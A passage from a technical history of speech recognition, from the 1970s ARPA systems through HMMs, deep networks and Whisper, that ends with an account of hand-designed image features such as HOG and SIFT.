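Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University put most of its effort into Hearsay-II, which answered spoken questions about a collection of AI abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues divided its knowledge among about a dozen independent programs called *knowledge sources*, as they describe in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. One cut the signal into segments and compared each with 98 templates of speech sounds. Others proposed syllables, words or phrases. The programs communicated only through a shared workspace, the *blackboard*, where they posted guesses, each with a time span and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. A guess at one level could trigger a program that worked at another, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting step looked most promising.

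For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the system worked from both ends towards the middle:

1. From the sounds alone, it proposed 90 words. Four of the six spoken words were among them, but "any" and "Feigenbaum" were not.
2. It joined neighboring words into short sequences. "And Feldman", at the end of the recording, received a rating of 90. A wrong guess, "Shaw and Marvin", received 75.
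3. The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman". A comparison with the sounds ruled out 76 of them, and "Feigenbaum" fitted best.
4. The system extended this phrase backwards to "by" and then to "any", where it met "are any", which it had built from the start of the sentence.
5. It went back to other openings, such as "are Reddy", which had scored higher than "are any". None led to a better complete sentence, so it stopped.

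The grammar contained knowledge of the task as well as of English. Instead of nouns it had categories such as Author, Topic and Year.

Hearsay-II often had to make early decisions on poor evidence. The words it proposed from the sounds included only about 75 per cent of those spoken, and a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average among some 20 competitors. In one test, choosing the most promising step each time reduced the share of sentences with any error from 48 to 29 per cent and more than halved the processing time. But the system could still abandon the right words before later evidence supported them.

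### Dragon's single network

James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, put all the knowledge into one mathematical model. In a *Markov process*, a system moves through a series of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. In a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), an observer cannot see the states, only signals that depend on them. Baker applied this model to speech in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975). The hidden state is the speaker's position in a sound, within a word, within a sentence. The signal is a set of acoustic measurements taken every 10 milliseconds.

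Baker illustrated the idea with a language of two sentences, "What did you see?" and "Where did you go?". Each sentence is a chain of words. Replacing every word with its sounds, and every sound with its acoustic segments, turns the two chains into a single network. Every path through the network is a permitted sentence, spoken with a particular timing. Baker's system, Dragon, followed all the paths in parallel and returned the one that best matched the recording.

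Baker reported tests of Dragon and Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, on 102 utterances by one speaker. Dragon recognised 49 per cent of the utterances and 83 per cent of the words, while Hearsay-I, running without its semantic module, recognised 31 and 55 per cent. But Dragon's complete search was slow, taking about 174 seconds to process each second of speech on the largest task, with 194 words.

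Dragon's model was statistical, but it did not learn its transition probabilities from data. Baker gave every state a 0.9 chance of repeating and a 0.1 chance of moving on, which implies that sounds last a tenth of a second on average. The program treated all ways of reaching a given point in the grammar as equally likely. Baker also picked the sound prototypes by hand from 50 training sentences, and people wrote the dictionary and grammars.

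### Harpy's beam search

Bruce Lowerre, also at Carnegie Mellon, compared the design choices in Hearsay-I and Dragon and used the results to build Harpy. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities. A compiler combined the grammar, a graph of possible pronunciations for each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet into the network. For the 1,011-word task that Harpy shared with Hearsay-II, compilation took 13 hours and produced 15,000 nodes.

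Harpy explored the network with *beam search*. It worked through the recording one segment at a time, extended every surviving path, and added a score for how well each new node matched the sound. It then dropped every path that scored more than a set amount below the best one, so it kept more paths when several interpretations fitted about equally well than when one stood out. It typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes. Unlike Dragon, it could discard the path that would have scored best in the end, but it ran far faster.

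Lowerre used semi-automatic methods to derive Harpy's sound templates and word forms from training recordings, but the grammar and word-boundary rules were handwritten.

### The results of 1976

Four complete systems reached the final tests. Two of them were HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from Bolt Beranek and Newman, and SDC, from the System Development Corporation. Semantic error is the share of sentences that a system misinterpreted, so a wrong word did not count if the system still got the meaning right.

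| System | Task | Test sentences | Speakers | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 22 | 1 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | Travel planning | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | Data retrieval | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met ARPA's goals. HWIM and SDC had different tasks with much looser grammars, so their error rates are a poor measure of how good their methods were. Only the two Carnegie Mellon systems are directly comparable, and the figures for Hearsay-II are rough. Its 9 per cent error rate represents two mistakes in 22 sentences. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives 16 per cent for the same simple grammar, measured on about 100 utterances from the training data, and Harpy did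 better than either figure.

Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a grammar and a method of dividing the signal into segments, so most of their hand-built knowledge was the same. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy won for three reasons. Its compiled network made search need so little computation that it could keep considering doubtful paths for longer. It had better handwritten rules for the boundaries between words. And because tests took less computation to run, its developers had debugged and tuned it much more.

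Harpy, the winner, does not fit Sutton's description of this competition as a victory for statistical methods based on HMMs, which he says did much more computation than their rivals. It had no transition probabilities, and Reddy wrote at the time that the systems after Dragon "do not use the Markov Model". It also used the least computation of the four systems. The result supports a narrower claim, similar to the one about move selection in chess, that a broad search through handwritten knowledge beat a selective search through much the same knowledge. A grammar that rules out most word sequences leaves fewer paths to search, and Reddy cited the project as one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system faster as well as more accurate.

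The IBM group that did the most to develop statistical speech recognition did not compete in ARPA's project. Its members attended the meetings by invitation, Frederick Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). He also remembers Dragon as "clearly the best" of the project's recognisers, but reports from the time contradict this. Dragon had identified 83 per cent of the words in tasks with vocabularies of up to 194 words, while Harpy had a word error rate of 3 per cent with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Jelinek seems to have confused two projects as well, since he illustrates the 1970s work with questions about warships from a DARPA task of the late 1980s. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on Dragon with him, later joined Jelinek's group. Dragon's approach was much closer to IBM's than Harpy's was.

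### IBM's noisy channel

IBM set up its speech group in 1972, partly because the company feared that computers would soon be fast enough for every existing purpose. Speech recognition promised to use a lot of computing power. Few of the group's members knew anything about speech, but Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their theses on information theory, which studies how to recover a message after noise has distorted it. They treated the speaker's words *W* as the message and the recorded sound *A* as the distorted version. The recogniser should choose the most probable words given the sound:

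Ŵ = arg max P(*W* | *A*) = arg max P(*A* | *W*) P(*W*)

"Arg max" means the word string that gives the largest value. The second form follows from Bayes' theorem, leaving out the division by the probability of the sound, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the choice. P(*A* | *W*), the *acoustic model*, gives the probability that these words would produce this sound. P(*W*), the *language model*, gives the probability that someone would say these words. If the sound fits "till Bob rings" twice as well as "tell Bob rings", but people say the second phrase ten times as often, the value for the second phrase is five times as large.

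The formula lets researchers build and train the two models separately. The acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, while the language model needs only text.

IBM began with an artificial grammar that generated sentences such as "Some matters survive never between those systems". The grammar determined the probability of each sentence. In about 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's office correspondence and had to estimate P(*W*) for natural English. The researchers thought the right method should involve English grammar but had no simple way to turn it into probabilities. At the suggestion of John Cocke, a computer designer, they used *trigrams*, which predict each word from the two before it. Trigram models are a kind of *n-gram* model, which uses sequences of *n* words.

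The obvious estimate is a ratio of counts. If "thank you" occurs 100 times in the training text and "for" follows it 40 times, the probability of "for" is 0.4. However, a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, and most never occur in any training text. A plain ratio would give them a probability of zero, so the recogniser could never output them. IBM therefore *smoothed* the estimate by mixing in the frequencies of shorter sequences:

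P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) = λ₃ *f*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + λ₂ *f*(*w*₃ | *w*₂) + λ₁ *f*(*w*₃)

Each *f* is a relative frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a trigram never occurred in the training text. If its last word follows the middle word 2 per cent of the time and makes up 0.1 per cent of all words, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061. This is small, but the recogniser can still choose the word if the sound supports it.

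IBM also introduced *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a task is. It equals 2^*H*, where *H* is the average uncertainty about the next word in bits. If eight words are equally likely at every point, *H* is 3 and the perplexity is 8. The ARPA groups had used the average number of permitted next words, which can be inflated by a few points where the grammar allows many words. If half the positions in a sentence allow two words and half allow 32, all equally likely, the average is 17 but the perplexity is still 8. Hearsay-II's grammar was uneven in this way, allowing 17 next words on average but up to 300 after words such as "about" and "on".

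### Training and decoding an HMM

IBM's acoustic model was a chain of small HMMs. A dictionary listed the *phones* (basic speech sounds) in each word, and each phone had its own HMM. Every hundredth of a second, the system reduced the sound to one of 200 labels.

An HMM has two sets of probabilities: those of moving from one state to another, and those of producing each label. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses worked out how to learn both in the late 1960s. Paul (1990), in *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, explains the procedure, known as the *forward-backward algorithm*:

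1. Start with rough values for all the probabilities.
2. For each training recording, consider every way of lining up the sound with the states, and weight each by its probability under the current model. A moment that could belong to either of two sounds counts partly towards each.
3. Turn these weighted counts into new probabilities. If the recordings spend a total of 1,000 time slices in a state and leave it 80 times, the new probability of leaving is 0.08.
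4. Repeat until the model stops improving.

Each round of training leaves the recordings at least as probable under the model as before, though the process may stop at a local optimum. A transcript of the words and a pronunciation dictionary are enough, so nobody has to mark where each sound starts and ends. Training also estimates a separate probability of leaving each sound, which Baker had set to 0.1 for every sound in Dragon.

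*Decoding* means finding the words in a new recording. A program can't feasibly try every path through the model's states, since even two states allow 2^200 paths through two seconds of speech cut into 200 slices. The *Viterbi algorithm*, which Dragon had also used, keeps only the best path into each state at each step. It can safely discard the others because all paths into the same state have the same possible continuations, so a path that scores worse at that point can't score better later.

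Suppose there are two states, the sounds "s" and "ee", and the system records each slice as a hiss or a hum. Both states are equally likely at the start. After each slice, the speaker stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. An "s" produces a hiss with probability 0.8 and a hum with probability 0.2, and an "ee" produces a hiss with probability 0.3 and a hum with probability 0.7. The system records hiss, hum, hiss.

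| Slice | Heard | Best path ending in "s" | Best path ending in "ee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiss | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.400 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.150 |
| 2 | Hum | 0.400 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 (from "s") | 0.150 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.084 (from "ee") |
| 3 | Hiss | 0.064 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.041 (from "s") | 0.084 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.020 (from "ee") |

Each cell shows the probability of the more likely of the two paths into it. For "s" in the second slice, the path from "ee" would have given 0.150 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.006. At the end, "s" has the higher value, and tracing its path backwards gives "s", "s", "s", with the hum as a brief disturbance. After two slices "ee" had the higher value, so a program that chose at that point would have been wrong, and a beam search that was too narrow would have made the same mistake.

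The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path. Many paths can produce the same words, so the most probable path does not always give the most probable words, but IBM accepted this imperfection.

### From Tangora to Sphinx

By 1984, IBM's system for office correspondence had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and ran in essentially real time. The group named it Tangora, after a typist who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. Speakers had to pause between words and train the system to their own voices, so it avoided some of the difficulties that Harpy had faced. But it handled five times as many words as Harpy, without an artificial grammar to narrow the choice. The main advantage of its trigram model was that it could be extended with more text alone, whereas Harpy needed someone to write its grammar, and its network grew very large as its language became more complex.

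According to Rabiner's *First-Hand: The Hidden Markov Model*, only Carnegie Mellon and IBM used HMMs for speech until the end of the 1970s. In 1980 the Institute for Defense Analyses invited a few outside researchers to a series of lectures, and some of them took the method to Bell Labs. Early HMMs lost detail because they converted the sound into a limited set of labels. During the 1980s, researchers at IBM and Bell Labs instead modelled measurements of the sound directly, using mixtures of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

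Many experts doubted that models as simple as HMMs could represent language. Linguists knew that a finite network cannot completely describe any natural language, and many AI researchers thought that grammar and meaning needed a richer model. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* argues that an HMM can be a useful approximation even if language is not a Markov process. If earlier words matter, the designer can add states that record them. Erman and colleagues had expected more complex tasks to cause problems for Harpy's single network, but the HMM systems that took over used the same kind of integrated search.

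In 1987 Carnegie Mellon introduced Sphinx, which recognised connected speech with a large vocabulary from speakers it had not been trained on. Its developers did this by training HMMs on recordings of many other people. By then DARPA was organising shared tests, so researchers could compare systems more fairly than in 1976. One test was the Resource Management task, which had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and included questions such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?". The main measure was the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets one word wrong, omits one and inserts one in a ten-word sentence has a rate of 30 per cent.

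Paul wrote in 1990 that HMMs outperformed all other available techniques, and Rabiner says they were the preferred technology by the early 1990s. Sphinx-II, another HMM system, had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. Statistical methods therefore won more than ten years after the 1970s competition in which Sutton places their victory, and about 15 years after Dragon's first demonstration.

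### What people still built by hand

HMM recognisers combined human knowledge with learning. "We do not know how to choose the form of this model automatically," Paul wrote. People therefore chose the form using their knowledge of speech, and used training to set the model's parameters.

| Part of the system | Harpy | Later HMM systems |
|---|---|---|
| Which words can follow which | Handwritten grammar | Trigram probabilities learned from text |
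| How each phone sounds | Templates, learned semi-automatically | Probabilities learned from recordings |
| How neighboring sounds affect each other | Handwritten rules at word boundaries, some learning within words | Separate models for phones in context, grouped automatically |
| Set of phones | Chosen by people | Chosen by people |
| Pronunciation of each word | Graphs, learned semi-automatically | Dictionary written by people |
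| Measurements taken from the signal | Designed by people | Designed by people |

The third row shows how linguistic knowledge was combined with learning from data. Phoneticians knew that a sound changes with its neighbors, so IBM modeled each phone together with the phones before and after it, a unit called a *triphone*. With about 50 phones, a separate model for every triphone would have required 125,000 models, too many to train. Decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions, learned from the data which differences in context mattered and grouped similar contexts together.

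Training also made some rules unnecessary. Baker had pointed out in 1975 that if a dictionary leaves out a common variation in pronunciation, the trained sound probabilities account for it automatically. Jelinek's group tried adding linguistic knowledge to the language model, in the form of the preceding words' parts of speech, but this did not improve its predictions.

Engineers still designed the signal measurements entirely by hand. Every 10 milliseconds, a typical recogniser took a window of about 25 milliseconds of sound, measured its strength at different frequencies, and converted the result into *mel-frequency cepstral coefficients*, a compact description based on a frequency scale that approximates human hearing. The conversion discarded some of the information in the sound, but it made HMM recognisers considerably more accurate because their Gaussian mixtures could not make good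 use of the fuller signal. The best systems used such features until about 2010.

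## Neural networks in speech recognition

Speech recognisers in 2005 still followed IBM's design, in which one search combined an acoustic model, a pronunciation dictionary and a language model. Around 2011, neural networks took over scoring the sounds. Later networks also removed the need for the dictionary and the hidden Markov model.

### Scoring sounds with Gaussian mixtures

Every 10 milliseconds, a recogniser had to work out how well the latest slice of sound, or *frame*, fitted each state of its HMMs. Each state had its own Gaussian mixture:

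p(*x* | *s*) = Σ *c*ₘ N(*x*; μₘ, σₘ²)

Here *x* is the list of measurements for the frame. Each N is a bell curve with center μₘ and spread σₘ, and the weights *c*ₘ add up to 1. With several curves, one state can cover different versions of the same sound, such as a vowel in a high voice and in a low one. A typical large system for telephone conversations had 9,304 states, 40 curves per state and 39 measurements per frame. Each curve has 39 centers, 39 spreads and a weight, for a total of 29.4 million numbers, all learned from data.

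The Gaussian mixtures were learned, but they worked well only on carefully engineered measurements. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that the bell curves in these mixtures treat the measurements as independent, whereas the energies in neighboring frequency bands rise and fall together. Cepstral coefficients are roughly independent, so they suited the mixtures better. Engineers also added the coefficients' rates of change, corrected for the length of the speaker's vocal tract, and fitted further transformations to each voice.

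By the 2000s, much of the progress came from adding stages of refinement and more training data. In IBM's recogniser for broadcast news, three late stages lowered the word error rate from 24.8 to 18.8 per cent. A larger version with more than eight times as much training data reached 16.0 per cent. Hinton and colleagues thought Gaussian mixtures, which combine bell curves, were a wasteful way to describe speech. They compared the problem to describing points near the surface of a sphere, which takes a few numbers with the right model but a great many bell curves.

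### The hybrids of the 1990s

Neural networks were an old alternative. In the late 1980s, Bourlard and Morgan's *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM* put a network inside an HMM recognizer. The network took a frame and its neighbors as input and output a probability for each phone. An HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the phone, so the system divided each output by the phone's share of the training data. Suppose the network gives "s" a probability of 0.6 and "z" 0.3, but "s" makes up 6 percent of the training frames and "z" only 2 percent. The scores are then 10 for "s" and 15 for "z", so the acoustic evidence favors "z". The dictionary and language model account for how common each sound is.

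Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, tested such a hybrid on the Resource Management task. Their network took nine frames at once and had about 1,000 hidden units, 69 outputs and over 300,000 weights. Training took one or two days on a purpose-built machine with 16 processors. On one test set, the network cut the word error rate of a simple HMM system from 11.0 to 5.8 per cent. The full HMM system, which had over 3,000 models of phones in context, had an error rate of 3.8 per cent on that set and also beat the network on the two others. Averaging the two systems' scores gave the best result on all three sets, with an error rate of 3.2 per cent on the first.

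Hybrids of neural networks and hidden Markov models (HMMs) could be very competitive. Bourlard and Morgan report in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* that Cambridge University's ABBOT did slightly better than the other leading systems in a European evaluation, with about a tenth of the computation. They also acknowledge that the best pure HMM systems still performed better on some tasks with a lot of training data.

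Accounting for each phone's context was an obstacle, because a separate output for every phone in every context would have required thousands of outputs. Morgan recalled in a talk recorded by SuperLectures that this did not seem a good idea with the data and computers of the time. His group instead used one network to estimate the phone and another to estimate the context given the phone. Making this work took them six months to a year and required smoothing methods from colleagues at the research institute SRI. A later system from Carnegie Mellon arranged many networks in a tree and matched its rivals, but it was very complicated.

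Gaussian mixtures also had a large research community, which had found many ways to adapt them to new speakers. These methods did not transfer easily to networks. Renals (2013), in *(Deep) Neural Networks*, adds that networks took a lot of computation to train and were harder to spread over many computers. Most groups that used networks used them to produce extra features for a Gaussian system, which could cut errors by 10 to 15 per cent. Morgan found this easier to promote because colleagues could try the features without giving up their own systems.

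### A deep network in the old pipeline

The method that finally displaced Gaussian mixtures was a larger version of the same hybrid:

1. An existing Gaussian system lines up the training recordings with their transcripts, which labels each frame with an HMM state.
2. A network with many hidden layers learns to predict the state from the frame and its neighbors.
3. The recogniser divides the network's outputs by the frequency of each state and uses them in place of the Gaussian scores. The HMM, the dictionary, the language model and the search stay as they were.

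Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, tried this on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded English sentences, with results from 2009 onwards. They used *pretraining*, in which each layer first learned, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below. With standard cepstral features, a six-layer network misidentified 23.4 per cent of phones without pretraining and 22.4 per cent with it. A highly tuned Gaussian system had an error rate of 21.7 per cent. An eight-layer network lowered this to 20.7 per cent using the plain energies in each frequency band, without the cepstral step.

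TIMIT results often failed to carry over to larger tasks. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, therefore provided more important evidence. They used Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, and gave the network one output for each of the 9,304 context-dependent states. Hinton and colleagues list the steps by which the word error rate fell on one of the test sets:

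| System | Training data | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, no neighboring frames | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| The same with five neighboring frames on each side | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, about as many weights | 309 hours | 19.6% |
| With a better alignment of sounds and states | 309 hours | 18.6% |
| With two thirds of the weights removed | 309 hours | 18.5% |
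| Gaussian mixtures with speaker adaptation and several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

Depth made the largest difference, 6.1 percentage points. Pretraining, which had revived interest in deep networks, contributed less than one point here. The network matched a Gaussian system that was trained on more than six times as much data and adapted to each speaker.

The 2012 paper was a joint statement by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and it covered five large tasks:

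| Task | Hours of training data | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with much more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The gain was smallest on broadcast news, where IBM's Gaussian system had the long series of refinements described above and the network used speaker-adapted features. The Switchboard baseline did not adapt to speakers, so the reduction of a third there partly reflects a simpler baseline. The gain was still large, and it grew. By 2013, Seide, in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, put the reduction at over 40 per cent and called it arguably the largest from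 any single technology in the field.

Gaussian mixtures were learned from data, as deep networks were, so the contest in speech recognition was between two kinds of learning, like AlphaZero's match with the shogi program Elmo. Sutton's essay presents deep learning in speech as a further step away from human knowledge, but the hand-built knowledge that lost its value was the engineering around the mixtures. In *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) examined two standard transformations of the signal, including the vocal-tract correction, and found that both helped shallow networks more than deep ones. This is presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learn something similar.

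Looking back, Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to using neighboring frames and context-dependent states. The states came from the older systems, and the hybrids of the 1990s had already used neighboring frames. But those hybrids lacked the computing power for many layers and thousands of outputs. Graphics chips now made training ten to a hundred times faster. Language models changed more slowly. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* reports that most leading systems still used n-grams in 2014.

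### One network from sound to text

A network that writes text directly has to cope with an unknown alignment. Two seconds of speech contain 200 frames but perhaps 25 letters, and the transcript doesn't show which frames belong to which letter. Graves, Fernández and colleagues solved this in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2006), usually shortened to CTC. At every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a *blank*, which stands for no new letter. A fixed rule turns the resulting string into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank:

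h h – e e – l l – l o o → h – e – l – l o → hello

The blank between the two groups of *l* keeps the double letter. Without it, the rule would merge all the *l*s and produce "helo".

Many strings collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Suppose a recording has two frames, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and gives the rest to the blank. The text "a" can come from "aa" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), "a–" (0.30) or "–a" (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20), for a total of 0.80. Training raises this total for the correct transcript. It uses a version of the forward-backward algorithm from HMM training, so it considers every alignment and doesn't need a Gaussian system to label the frames.

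CTC predicts each symbol independently of the others, so it learns little about spelling or grammar. Graves and Jaitly measured the effect in *Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014). On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, their network had a word error rate of 27.3 per cent by itself, 21.9 per cent with a list of permitted words and 8.2 per cent with a trigram language model. The network did not need a pronunciation dictionary, but its accuracy still depended heavily on a separate model of English.

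*Attention* models address this weakness. One network turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and a second writes the text one piece at a time. Before each piece, the second network assigns a weight to each vector and takes the weighted average, so it can draw mainly on the relevant part of the recording. It also receives the text it has written so far, so it learns a language model too. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), by Chan, Jaitly and colleagues, reported an error rate of 14.1 per cent on Google voice searches, or 10.3 with an added language model, against 8.0 for the best network-HMM hybrid. *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018), by Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, reported an attention model that beat Google's best conventional system, with an error rate of 5.6 per cent against 6.7, using 12,500 hours of training data.

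| Part of the system | Gaussian mixtures and HMM | Deep network and HMM | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal measurements | Cepstral features with many corrections | Often plain frequency-band energies | Usually frequency-band energies |
| Phone set | Chosen by people | Chosen by people | None; the output is letters or pieces of words |
| Pronunciation dictionary | Written by people | Written by people | None |
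| Alignment of sound and text | Learned by the HMM | Usually taken from a Gaussian system | Learned by the network |
| Language model | Separate n-grams | Separate, at first n-grams | Separate with CTC, mostly built in with attention |

### The human parity claims of 2016

In October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system had matched professional transcribers. On the Switchboard test from 2000, the system's error rate was 5.8 per cent and the transcribers' was 5.9, compared with 16.1 for Seide's network. On CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and family, the system's error rate was 11.0 per cent and the transcribers' was 11.3. The system combined several neural networks but still used an HMM and a pronunciation dictionary.

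Microsoft's claim to have matched human accuracy depended on how well the human transcribers had done. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM had the same recordings transcribed more carefully, and the best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on CallHome. By that standard, Microsoft's system was close to human accuracy on Switchboard but far from it on CallHome. They also pointed out that most of the speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, which makes it easier than a test with new speakers. Microsoft's system reached 5.1 per cent on Switchboard in 2017, but neither result was much evidence of how well it would handle noisy rooms, unfamiliar accents or several people talking at once.

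### Whisper and its successors

A system can do well on one benchmark by learning the peculiarities of its recordings. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained Whisper, an attention model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, using whatever transcripts came with it (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). That was over 2,000 times as much audio as the 309 hours in Switchboard. On LibriSpeech, a test of people reading audiobooks, Whisper's error rate of 2.7 per cent was no better than that of a model trained on LibriSpeech. On a range of other English recordings, Whisper made 55 per cent fewer errors than that model.

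Whisper's developers made some decisions by hand. The input is still a set of energies on the mel scale. The developers also wrote rules to remove machine-made transcripts from the training data and to catch errors in transcripts of long recordings. For example, if a passage of output compresses unusually well, which suggests that the model is stuck repeating itself, the program tries again.

Newer systems attach a speech network to a large language model to use the knowledge of language it learned from text. In July 2025 one such system, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, led the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison on eight English test sets. Its average word error rate was 5.6 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent for Whisper large-v3. Canary-Qwen's error rate was 1.6 per cent on the easier LibriSpeech recordings, but 10.2 per cent on meetings and 10.5 per cent on company earnings calls.

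Recognition is also worse for some speakers and languages. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial systems on interviews and found average error rates of 35 per cent for Black Americans and 19 per cent for white Americans. Those systems are now old, but the study shows that a single average can hide large differences between groups. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages, but it gets at least one character in ten wrong for 22 per cent of them.

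Models that write fluent text can also make a new kind of mistake. Whisper sometimes invents whole sentences, especially during pauses, whereas a Gaussian system that misheard a word usually produced a similar-sounding one. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues reported invented text in about 1 per cent of the recordings they tested. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, such as references to violence that the speaker had never made. The word error rate counts an invented sentence as a few inserted words, so a system with a low error rate can still attribute sentences to people who never said them.

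## From designed to learned features in computer vision

Most of a computer vision system used to be a hand-designed description of the image, the kind of component that deep networks made much less necessary in speech recognition. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nearly all of them change if the camera moves slightly or the light changes, even though the photograph still shows the same object. Researchers spent decades designing features that would stay the same despite such changes.

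Early computer vision programs used geometry to recognize objects. In the early 1960s, Lawrence Roberts at MIT wrote a program that found the edges in photographs of blocks and matched them to three-dimensional models of simple solids. In the 1970s, Thomas Binford proposed describing more complicated objects with *generalized cylinders*, the shapes that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis and changes size. A bottle, for example, is a circle that moves upwards and shrinks at the neck. Rodney Brooks built a system that used generalized cylinders to look for aircraft in aerial photographs. Such programs needed a handwritten model of each type of object and clean outlines, which ordinary photographs rarely contain.

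### The engineered pipeline

By the 2000s, most systems described small patches of the image by the directions of the edges inside them, and no longer tried to reconstruct an object's shape. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick, Donahue and colleagues credit much of a decade's progress to two such descriptions: SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), by David Lowe, and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), by Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs.

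HOG starts with the change in brightness around each pixel. The program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbor from that of the right one to get *g*ₓ, and the upper neighbor from the lower one to get *g*ᵧ. The strength of the change is √(*g*ₓ² + *g*ᵧ²), and its direction is the angle whose tangent is *g*ᵧ/*g*ₓ. The program then divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and gives each cell nine bins, one for every 20 degrees of direction. In the simplest version, each pixel adds its strength to the bin for its direction. Here are four of a cell's 64 pixels:

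| Left, right | Above, below | *g*ₓ | *g*ᵧ | Strength | Direction | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 90 | 60, 90 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 37° | 20–40° |
| 50, 80 | 70, 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0° | 0–20° |
| 60, 60 | 40, 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 90° | 80–100° |
| 50, 98 | 50, 86 | 48 | 36 | 60 | 37° | 20–40° |

After these four pixels, the 0–20° bin holds 30, the 20–40° bin holds 110 and the 80–100° bin holds 60. Once all 64 pixels have contributed, the nine totals show the strength and orientation of the edges in the cell, but not their exact positions. An edge can therefore move by a pixel without changing the totals much.

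Brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount leaves the totals unchanged, because HOG uses only differences between pixel values. Doubling the contrast doubles the totals, so the program groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 and rescales each block's vector of 36 numbers to a standard length. According to the course slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, a window of 64 × 128 pixels, roughly the proportions of a standing person, contains 7 × 15 blocks and so yields 3,780 numbers.

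SIFT is similar but describes a patch around a single point, usually with 128 numbers. A typical system for naming the object in a picture used it in three steps:

1. **Describe.** The program computes SIFT descriptors for thousands of patches.
2. **Encode.** Beforehand, the developers have grouped the descriptors from many training pictures into a few thousand clusters, called a *visual vocabulary*. The program assigns each new descriptor to the nearest cluster, or "visual word", and counts how often each word occurs.
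3. **Classify.** For each category, a linear classifier multiplies the counts by learned weights and adds them up. Most systems used a *support vector machine* (SVM), which chooses weights that leave the widest possible gap between pictures that belong to the category and pictures that don't.

Counting words discards their positions. A system from the University of Amsterdam restored some of this information by keeping separate counts for different parts of each region. It used three color and grey versions of SIFT with 4,000 words each, and produced about 360,000 numbers per region.

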